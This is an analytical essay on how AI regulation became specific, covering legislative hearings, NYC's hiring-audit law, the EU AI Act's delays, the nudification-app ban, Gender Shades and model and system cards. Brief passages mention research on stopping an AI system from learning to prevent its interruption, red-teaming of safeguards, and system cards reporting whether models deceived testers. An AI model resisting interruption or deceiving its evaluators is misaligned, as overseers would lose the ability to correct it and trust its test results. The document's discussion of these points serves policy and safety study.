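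The subject came up again when Graham Stringer asked the next witnesses how anyone could hold a system to account without knowing how it reached its conclusions. Cotton-Barratt called this "a real obstacle". The chair, Nicola Blackwood, said that most people would never understand the algorithms but might learn to trust a verification process between them and the machine. She asked how far off such a process was. Cotton-Barratt said that a few people were researching it at a broad level, and that the main problem was that there weren't more of them. For most technologies, he said, he would have thought it too early to start, because researchers learn more once they have real systems to examine.

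Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, attributed part of the neglect to researchers' focus on slightly better scores at well-defined tasks, such as classifying images. They had treated interpreting their algorithms as a secondary goal. He thought this was starting to change. In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper on problems in AI safety, and Google DeepMind was reportedly working with Oxford academics on a way to interrupt an AI system without the system learning to prevent interruptions.

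The witnesses were right that the science was missing, and without it some laws would not work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told the committee that developers should be able to prove, test and measure a system's safety and "ethical compliance" before deploying it. A statute requiring this would have either banned most machine learning or gone unenforced. But many useful rules don't require proof. A legislature can make developers pay for any harm their systems cause, as Scherer proposed, or require a new test whenever a system changes. Cotton-Barratt said that people might accept an opaque system if statistics showed that it was safer, although he added that "we should perhaps be unhappy" if they did.

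### Missing data

Statistics of that kind were scarce. In April 2018 Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to a House subcommittee. He also helped to produce the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, identified four gaps:

- Companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret.
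- Robotics had no standard environments for testing.
- There was little information, for states or whole countries, about where governments and businesses were using AI.
- There was little coordinated evaluation of whether AI was ready for fields such as healthcare.

Researchers could describe progress precisely where they had a shared test, as in image recognition. The effects on society were much less clear. Clark quoted one forecast that AI would cause a net loss of about 5 million jobs worldwide by 2020, and another that it would cause a net gain of half a million.

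Regulators could not easily have gathered the data by watching the industry, either. Scherer pointed out that AI projects might need little physical infrastructure and that dozens of people in different countries could work on the same project. Outsiders might also fail to spot a dangerous feature in the finished system. But he thought the growing role of large corporations would make regulation easier.

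Clark went further than Greg Brockman, his colleague at OpenAI, did in 2016. He wanted long-term funding for measurement and suggested putting one agency in charge of it, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the US government. He also raised the possibility of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995.

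No witness had the data to name a maximum accident rate for AI, or a test score above which a system needed a licence. But witnesses could still have proposed a duty to report, because the self-driving car companies had the figures that Clark wanted and a legislature could have ordered the companies to disclose them.

### The case for waiting

Many witnesses would not have asked for a new rule even with a good definition and a reliable test. In July 2016, Adam Thierer and Andrea Castillo, of the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued against early regulation in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a response to the White House's request for information that has the same title as the report that followed. Thierer and Castillo (2016) favored "permissionless innovation", which means that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone makes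 a compelling case that it will seriously harm society, and that governments can deal with problems later. They opposed the precautionary principle, which they described as requiring developers to prove in advance that an invention will do no harm.

Their main argument was that a regulator who acts early has to guess which dangers will materialise. If the guess is wrong, the rule prevents useful experiments, including some that might have made the technology safer. Guessing was especially risky with AI because the term covered so many things that a rule suited to one application could obstruct another. Thierer and Castillo also thought waiting had worked before, since the United States had left the internet largely alone from the early 1990s and had come to lead the industry. Delay could be expensive, since an estimate they cited said AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion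 to the world economy over ten years.

Witnesses to the Lords gave other reasons. The law firm Kemp Little said that overly specific legislation could be almost out of date by the time it was enacted. Bradley Love of the Alan Turing Institute pointed out that the law already dealt with faulty products and harmful computer code. The trade association techUK thought that data protection law, which the EU was about to strengthen, already covered the main concerns. Joseph Reger, a regional chief technology officer at Fujitsu, thought that AI was a race and that regulation would slow Britain down.

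Events since then support part of this case. A general AI law passed in 2016 would have been written for narrow systems. Scherer's scheme, among the most careful of the time, put complete source code first among the things a developer had to disclose, though it also had a catch-all for anything else relevant to safety. But it is hard to predict a machine-learning system's behavior from its source code, because most of that behavior depends on the training data and the parameters. Similarly, the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them before the Act passed in 2024.

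Thierer and Castillo would have governments wait until someone had made a compelling case that a technology was harmful, but making that case takes evidence, and Clark's testimony shows how little anyone was collecting. David Collingridge had warned that by the time the harm is obvious, change may be slow and expensive. The Law Society warned the Commons in 2016 about the drawbacks of waiting for the courts to settle liability, but a year later it told the Lords that AI was still in its infancy and that it would be advisable to wait.

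Some witnesses wanted to act at once. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics said that nobody could guarantee that algorithms were free of bias, and that delay would perpetuate injustice. The law firm Bristows argued that regulation could help companies by making the public trust their products, as it had in aviation. Waiting was probably right for a general law on AI. It was harder to justify for rules requiring companies to report accidents or disclose basic facts about where AI was in use, because these would have cost companies fairly little and let legislators see whether they needed to do more.

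Thierer and Castillo also complained that people who wanted regulation often lacked specifics, but then listed several concrete proposals, including Scherer's act, a Federal Robotics Commission, and a safety agency for algorithms. So by the summer of 2016, specific ideas were available in law journals and think-tank reports. These ideas had little effect on the hearings, partly because committees invited few of the people who wrote such articles and reports, and partly because many witnesses who discussed regulation opposed it.

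### Principles in place of rules

Companies, governments and professional bodies wrote ethical principles instead. The law firm Baker McKenzie told the Lords that the government should encourage ethical frameworks rather than legal ones, so that industry could regulate itself. Clark hoped that principles would lead to law, and told Congress that norms could become "templates for law" once developers and officials agreed on them. He also thought norms could work without legislation. When researchers exposed bias in AI systems, the companies running them had usually made substantial changes.

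*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) covers 84 sets of principles and guidelines, most of them from after 2016. It sorts their contents into eleven broad principles. The most common, transparency, appeared in 73 documents, and no principle appeared in all 84. Documents that shared a principle often differed on what it meant, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice.

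A principle of transparency does not specify whether it applies to the firm that builds a lending system, the bank that uses it, or both. It also does not specify what they must do. The bank could publish the source code, describe the training data, give each rejected applicant a reason, or just tell customers that a computer made the decision. Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that a system might be transparent to its programmers, its users or the whole public, and in more or less detail. An inspector could not check compliance until someone had chosen among these options, and a voluntary guideline typically provides no inspector and no penalty. The principle therefore leaves all five questions open, although it does indicate what a duty might be about.

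Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that better wording would not be enough without institutions to apply the principles. He compared AI with medicine, whose ethical principles are also very general. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. They can learn what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history, and they have tested ways of turning principles into practice. A doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise. AI developers had nothing comparable. Many worked for companies whose interests might conflict with those of the people their systems affected, and no professional body could stop them from working.

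### Checking developers' claims

In April 2020 Miles Brundage of OpenAI and nearly sixty co-authors, including Clark, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They observed that ethical principles were not binding and that outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer was following them, so they asked how outsiders could check developers' claims. A regulator might need to trace the steps that led to a driverless car's crash, for example, and a company might want to know whether its competitors were cutting corners on safety.

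Brundage and his co-authors proposed ten mechanisms and grouped them under institutions, software and hardware. Several have counterparts in two later laws, the EU's AI Act of 2024 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The EU law puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and on the most capable general-purpose models.

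| Mechanism | What it offers outsiders | Counterpart in the two laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Institutions** | | |
| Third-party audits | Independent experts check the developer's claims | EU: outside assessment of some high-risk systems. California: large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Red-team exercises | People attack a system on purpose to find its flaws | EU: a duty for the most capable general-purpose models |
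| Bias and safety bounties | Anyone who reports a flaw can earn a reward | None |
| Sharing of incidents | Others learn how systems have failed | Both: developers report serious incidents to the authorities |
| **Software** | | |
| Audit trails | Investigators can reconstruct what happened | EU: high-risk systems must keep automatic logs |
| Interpretability | People can understand why a system gave an answer | EU, in part: those who deploy high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output |
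| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers can show that they protect personal data | No separate duty |
| **Hardware** | | |
| Secure hardware for machine learning | Chips help to confirm claims about privacy and security | None |
| Precise measurement of computing power | Others can check how much computation a project used | Both use training compute to help decide which developers they cover |
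| Computing power for academics | Independent researchers can test industry's claims | California: a consortium to plan a public computing cluster |

The similarities do not prove that legislators took these ideas from Brundage and his co-authors. Incident reporting is much older than AI, and the American drone rule of 2016 already set a ten-day deadline for it. Most of the institutional mechanisms did not depend on solving the problem Jennings had described to MPs. A red team can find a dangerous flaw without knowing how the model works, although it cannot show that there are no others.

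The proposal on computing power changed the most on its way into law. Brundage and his co-authors wanted at least one AI company to report in great detail the computing power used in a single project, to test whether such figures could help outsiders check claims. Legislators instead used such figures to decide which companies a law should cover.

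## Early AI rules that were specific, and what made them so

The European Union adopted a binding rule on decisions made by computers in April 2016, a month before Nick Jennings told MPs that scientists did not really know how to check a system that learns. San Francisco and Illinois adopted specific rules on particular uses of AI in 2019. None of these laws required a new way of measuring AI systems, so they are the best evidence that the early witnesses could have been more specific.

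### Three narrow rules

The European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. A typical case is a bank letting software reject loan applications. The bank may still do this if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

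Article 22 of the GDPR never uses the term "AI", so it doesn't have to define it. It applies equally to a neural network and a spreadsheet formula. The EU's 1995 data protection directive had a similar article, so the rule isn't a response to recent technology.

The word "solely" makes Article 22 hard to apply. A bank could have an employee approve every rejection without reading the file, and an inspector would have to find out how much influence that employee really had. The EU's Court of Justice did not settle a related point until December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

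San Francisco's rule is simpler. On 14 May 2019 the city's Board of Supervisors voted to ban city departments from using face recognition. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, a department may not obtain, retain, access or use the technology. The code defines it in one sentence, as an automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify people from their faces. The ban does not cover businesses, private residents, or federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The police had tested face recognition between 2013 and 2017 but weren't using it at the time of the vote, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, so the supervisors did not expect to lose much.

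Even this short definition unexpectedly covered city-issued phones that could be unlocked with a face, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors revised the clause later in 2019. The ordinance's sponsor, Aaron Peskin, had told reporters that it would need amending (Fortune, 2019).

By banning face recognition, the supervisors avoided the harder question of what error rate to accept before letting the police use it. The Gender Shades study had found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other people. But some supporters of the ban worried more that the technology would become too accurate. Brian Hofer, who chaired the privacy commission in neighbouring Oakland, told Fortune that his biggest concern was that it would "get too good".

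The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, passed in 2019, covers employers that ask applicants for jobs in the state to record video interviews and then use AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must tell the applicant that AI may be used, explain how it works and what general types of characteristics it considers, and get the applicant's consent. Employers may share the videos only as needed to evaluate the applicant, and must delete them within 30 days if the applicant asks, according to AGORA's summary of the Act.

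Illinois required much less than the House of Lords committee, which a year earlier had wanted a full explanation of each important decision. An employer can send every applicant the same general description of its software, without having to work out why the software marked a particular person down. This makes the duty easy to meet, but applicants learn little from the description.

| Question | GDPR, Article 22 | San Francisco | Illinois |
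| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does it cover? | Organisations that make serious decisions about people by automated means alone | City departments | Employers that use AI to analyse applicants' video interviews |
| What must they do? | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies, and then usually offer human review | Not obtain, keep or use face recognition | Notify, explain, get consent, and delete videos on request |
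| How can anyone tell? | Examine how the organisation reached the decision | Look through contracts, purchases and devices | Look at the notices and consent records |
| Who checks? | National data protection authorities and the courts | The courts, if someone affected sues | The act names nobody |
| What happens to those who fail? | A fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A court can order the city to comply | The act sets no penalty |

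All three rules attach a duty to something an organisation does, such as buying a product or turning down a loan. An inspector can check compliance mostly from paperwork, without understanding the software. But none of the rules requires the software to work well. An Illinois employer could fully comply with the act while using a tool that favours applicants with better lighting.

### New York City's impact ratio

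With Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, New York City tried to measure whether hiring software was fair. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection finished the detailed rules in April 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two postponements, and began enforcement on 5 July.

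The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

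The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group. First the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of the group's members whom the tool moves forward. Then:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the women and 80 of the men. The selection rates are 25 percent and 40 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or 0.625, and the men's is 1. If a tool gives each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

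The calculation is simple enough for anyone with the data to repeat, but it doesn't show why the rates differ. The ratio would be the same whether the tool was biased against women or the men in this pool had more relevant experience. It also doesn't account for sample size. If the tool advanced 5 of 20 women and 8 of 20 men, the ratio would again be 0.625, though that gap could easily be chance. The city's rules partly address this by letting auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

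The ratio came from American employment regulation, not AI research. Regulators had compared selection rates in this way since 1978, when the federal government issued its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring method has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages one group even if the employer applies the same rule to everyone. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, may then investigate. In the example, the tool would have had to advance 64 women instead of 50 to reach 0.8. The guideline is only a rule of thumb, so a ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove discrimination and a higher one doesn't rule it out.

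Local Law 144 does not require a ratio of 0.8 or any other minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.625, keep using the tool and still comply with the city's law. The employer might stop using the tool for fear of a lawsuit under other laws, or because applicants read the audit and apply elsewhere.

The federal benchmark is in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the main federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date of January 2027, but it had not seen a final rule at the time of writing. The city's formula is in its own rules and doesn't depend on the federal guidelines,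 but without those guidelines employers would have less reason to care whether a published ratio is above or below 0.8.

### How many employers complied

Wright and colleagues set out to measure compliance a few months after enforcement began. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The 391 employers were mainly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask for corrections.

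Eighteen of the 391 employers had posted an audit, thirteen had posted a notice to candidates, and eleven had posted both. These counts don't measure how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside a company knows whether the law applies to it. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may use one that it considers exempt, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said the law did not apply.

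The city's definition of a covered tool gives employers a lot of room. The law applies if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a human decision

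New York's regulator based its definition on how much the software influences hiring decisions, which only the employer can observe. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one will need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. San Francisco's supervisors instead defined a technology, and their definition unintentionally covered a few phones.

The results that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths guideline. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a good reason to withhold a low ratio, because publishing it could help someone sue them for discrimination, which may cost far more than the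 city's fines. The law also leaves employers to decide whether it covers them, which helps explain why most of the published results are favourable.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. It also reports that when the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

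The 32 companies had all published audits and came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. They were therefore making some effort to comply, and the review doesn't cover companies that had published nothing. The potential problems involved the auditor's independence, the data and the method, among other things. Some of these problems may come from the rules themselves, which, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

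The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that, with limited resources, it mostly responded to complaints. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to find out why complaints were so rare. According to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller's auditors found that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but seldom used it, although Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power.

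Local Law 144 is very specific only about the number an auditor must calculate, and the technique for calculating it was more than forty years old. The law's failures are in scope and enforcement, and better ways of measuring bias would have done little to fix them. The city could have required employers to register every hiring tool or to file audits in a public database, and neither requirement would have needed new science.

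### The EU borrows from product safety law

In April 2021, a few months before New York passed its law, the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal was far broader than any of these local laws, and the Commission made it specific by copying the EU's system for regulating products such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

Under that system, legislators set essential requirements in general terms, and technical committees then write harmonised standards that say how to meet them. For example, EU law says that toys for children under three must not have parts that a child could swallow or inhale. Under the standard, a part fails if it fits entirely inside a cylinder about 32 millimetres across. If a manufacturer follows the standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirement. The manufacturer can choose not to follow the standard, but then it must prove in some other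 way that the toy is safe. Before selling a product, the manufacturer puts it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements. It can do the check itself for many products, but for riskier ones it must use a notified body, an independent organisation approved by the government.

The AI Act sets requirements for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI that is either a product EU law already requires to be independently checked or a safety component of such a product. The second is a list of uses, including hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list gave legislators a workable scope without a precise definition of AI, since a company generally knows whether it is selling software for sorting job applications. Companies can usually check for themselves whether systems on the list comply. Only for biometric systems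 on the list may the Act require a notified body, which is an independent assessor.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" and suitable human oversight. The 2021 draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which hardly any large dataset is, and the final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Vague requirements are normal in product safety law because technical standards supply the details. But while toy makers could use a 32-millimetre cylinder to check whether a part was a choking hazard, nobody had an equivalent test for whether a hiring tool was accurate enough.

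In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The duties for the listed uses were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026, days before the first date, the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change and has been in force since 27 July, gives the official reasons. It cites delays to standards, common specifications (a substitute that the Commission can write itself) and other guidance, and member states' delays in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act. According to the regulation, these delays together risked raising companies' costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

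There are good reasons to take the explanation about standards seriously. The Commission first proposed postponing the duties until standards and other support were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. If it had only wanted to give industry more time, it could have just picked a later date. Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and these went into the final text. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also says that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to standards before the duties began, though Danish Standards is a national standards body and has an interest in standards seeming important.

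The missing standards also affected manufacturers. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Without those standards or specifications, the manufacturer would need a notified body to assess the product, and the arrangements for approving those bodies were also late.

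But late standards are only part of the explanation. Following a standard is voluntary, so the duties could legally have started without any, and companies would have had to show compliance in their own way. The EU made a political judgement that this would cost too much. The same regulation also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, gave medium-sized companies some of the concessions that small ones already had, and moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into a separate law. These changes had little to do with standards, which suggests that legislators also wanted to lighten the burden on business. And slow standards don't prove that the science was missing, since committees that work by consensus can take years over things that engineers already understand.

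Late standards were probably the main reason for the delay, and the wish to cut costs made legislators more willing to accept it. The EU had borrowed a legal form that worked for toys, but the form did not supply the technical content. By contrast, the Act's outright bans, such as the ban on building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, have applied since February 2025 without any harmonised standards.

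### The ban on "nudification" apps

The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It followed an outcry earlier that year over images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban was in force less than a year after the outcry, while the high-risk duties will start more than six years after the Commission proposed them, if they start on time.

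Legislators could move fast partly because they could describe the harm exactly. The European Union's regulation lists the parts of the body that count as intimate. The depiction has to be realistic, so a cartoon is exempt. Consent has to be specific and explicit. Editing an existing intimate picture counts only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity shown. A person could apply most of these tests by looking at the image, without knowing anything about the model that made it, although they couldn't tell from the image whether the person shown had consented.

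It is harder to say which companies have broken the rule. An app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs is clearly illegal. Someone who uses a lawful image generator for that purpose also breaks the law. But the company behind a general image generator doesn't intend its product to do this, and a ban on everything that could produce such a picture would cover most image generators. The regulation therefore prohibits selling a general system only if two conditions hold. Producing the banned material must be a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light.

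The regulation suggests safeguards such as removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering what it produces. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A regulator can test this by trying to make the system produce the banned output. For child sexual abuse material, where such a test could be a crime, the ban allows for testing by people who have a defence under national law. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

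But the regulation doesn't specify how many attempts a tester should make, or how many may succeed before the safeguards count as inadequate. This hardly matters for the undressing apps, but an enforcer dealing with a chatbot like Grok, whose images prompted the ban, would have to choose those numbers or persuade a court to rule without them.

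## Model cards and the duty to document a model

A legislature that cannot say how safe a model must be can still require the developer to document the model, the tests and the results. The ethics guidelines of the late 2010s called for transparency but did not settle what developers should disclose. Researchers drew up usable lists of what to disclose in 2018, and the EU and California put similar lists into law in 2024 and 2025.

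### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels the person in a photograph as male or female. None of the companies' documentation gave results for this task on existing tests. Such results would not have helped much, because about 80 and 86 percent of the people in the two tests the paper examined had lighter skin.

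Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, then split each category by gender to get four groups. They ran the tests in April and May 2017.

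| Share of faces mislabelled (percent) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Two of the programs misclassified a third of the darker-skinned women, on a question where random guessing would be wrong half the time. The pictures were also easy, since most of the politicians faced the camera and held still.

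The overall figure hides this because it is an average weighted by the size of each group. For Microsoft:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3 percent

In IJB-A, a US government test set, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4 percent were lighter-skinned men. With that mix, the same four error rates would average about 2.2 percent. Microsoft's program would appear to make just over a third as many errors, without any change to the software.

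Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the South African portraits separately to check whether poorer photographs explained the errors on African faces. The South African pictures were of good quality, and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. Skin colour itself may not be the cause, since it may go along with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data. But a customer deciding whether to buy the software needs the error rates more than the explanation.

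### Datasheets and model cards

Timnit Gebru also helped to write two proposals for making it routine to provide this kind of information. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) starts from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It proposes a similar sheet for every dataset, with questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The creators of a dataset would explain who paid for it, whether the people in it had consented, and what information was missing. The questions are worded to require more than a "yes" or "no".

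A capacitor's datasheet relies on international standards for testing capacitors, but AI had no equivalent standards. Gebru and colleagues therefore said that a datasheet was not meant to prove what a dataset contained.

The second proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), suggested that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page document under nine headings. The invented card below is for a model like the one described earlier, which spots fraudulent logins.

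| Heading | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model details | Version 2, March 2019. A neural network built by Example Ltd, with an email address for questions |
| Intended use | Blocks suspicious logins to online shops until the customer confirms by phone. Not for banks |
| Factors | The customer's age, and whether the customer is abroad. Disability may also matter, but the test data does not record it |
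| Metrics | Share of honest logins blocked; share of fraudulent logins missed. The model blocks any login that scores above 0.9 |
| Evaluation data | 10,000 honest and 500 fraudulent logins, held back from training |
| Training data | 2 million logins from three British shops, whose contracts forbid further detail |
| Quantitative analyses | Blocks 1.9 percent of honest logins and misses 8 percent of fraudulent ones. Breakdown below |
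| Ethical considerations | A blocked customer who cannot use a phone may lose access to a refund |
| Caveats and recommendations | Do not block older customers abroad automatically. Test on more of them |

The breakdown is the part that Gender Shades inspired most directly:

| Honest logins blocked | At home | Abroad | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65 | 70 of 7,000 (1%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 110 of 8,000 (1.4%) |
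| 65 and over | 36 of 1,800 (2%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) |
| Total | 106 of 8,800 (1.2%) | 84 of 1,200 (7%) | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) |

A developer who checked age and location separately would find error rates of 4 and 7 percent, and might think both tolerable. Only checking them together would show that the model blocks more than a fifth of honest logins by older customers abroad. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted results for combinations of factors as well as for each factor alone, with confidence intervals where possible. Older customers abroad account for only 200 logins, so the 95 percent interval for their error rate runs from roughly 16 to 28 percent.

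"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one of them for a program that scores online comments for "toxicity". The card shows that the first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that version five did better. It describes the training data only in outline because the data was proprietary.

None of this required an advance in computer science. As Mitchell and colleagues pointed out, the US Food and Drug Administration had required drug companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998. A witness in 2016 could have proposed the same for AI. The 2018 papers added a list of what to ask, with worked examples, and developers soon got used to filling it in. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, adopted model cards, and *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts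 more than 2,000 academic citations for each of the two proposals.

### From model card to system card

The nine headings suit a model with one job. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and translate poetry, so it has no single error rate, and its developer can't list everyone it will affect. Its safety also depends on things outside the model, such as filters on what users type and rules about what they may do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" describing the dangers its testers had found and the measures the company had taken against them. But in its technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the training compute and how it had built the training data, citing competition and safety. The public therefore learned much more about the risks than they would have from a 2018 card, but less about the model itself.

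System cards have since become very long. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* condenses 28 cards from nine AI companies into trading cards so that readers can compare them. It lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 28,000 words, compared with perhaps a thousand for a two-page card.

A system card from a leading company now typically begins with a short account of the model and its training. Most of the rest is test results, which cover whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, how often it gives harmful answers, how well its safeguards withstood attacks by testers, and whether it deceived anyone during testing. The card may also describe tests by outside organisations, and it usually explains why the company thought the model safe enough to release.

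*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that even the original cards served engineers and regulators better than the people a model affects. The concern applies more strongly to a document as long as a short book.

### The European form

The AI Act made documentation compulsory for companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market. The duty began in August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to document models they released before then. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A company must:

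- keep technical documentation, and hand it over if the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority asks for it
- give a shorter set of facts to firms that build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the first two, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The training summary is the only one of these documents that the public is sure to see. It follows a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

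*Annex XI* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists the minimum contents of a model's technical documentation. They include the tasks the model is for, its architecture and number of parameters, where its data came from, the computing resources used to train it, and its energy use. For models with systemic risk, the company must add its evaluation results and methods and, where applicable, a description of its adversarial testing. *Annex XII* has a shorter list for firms that build on the model.

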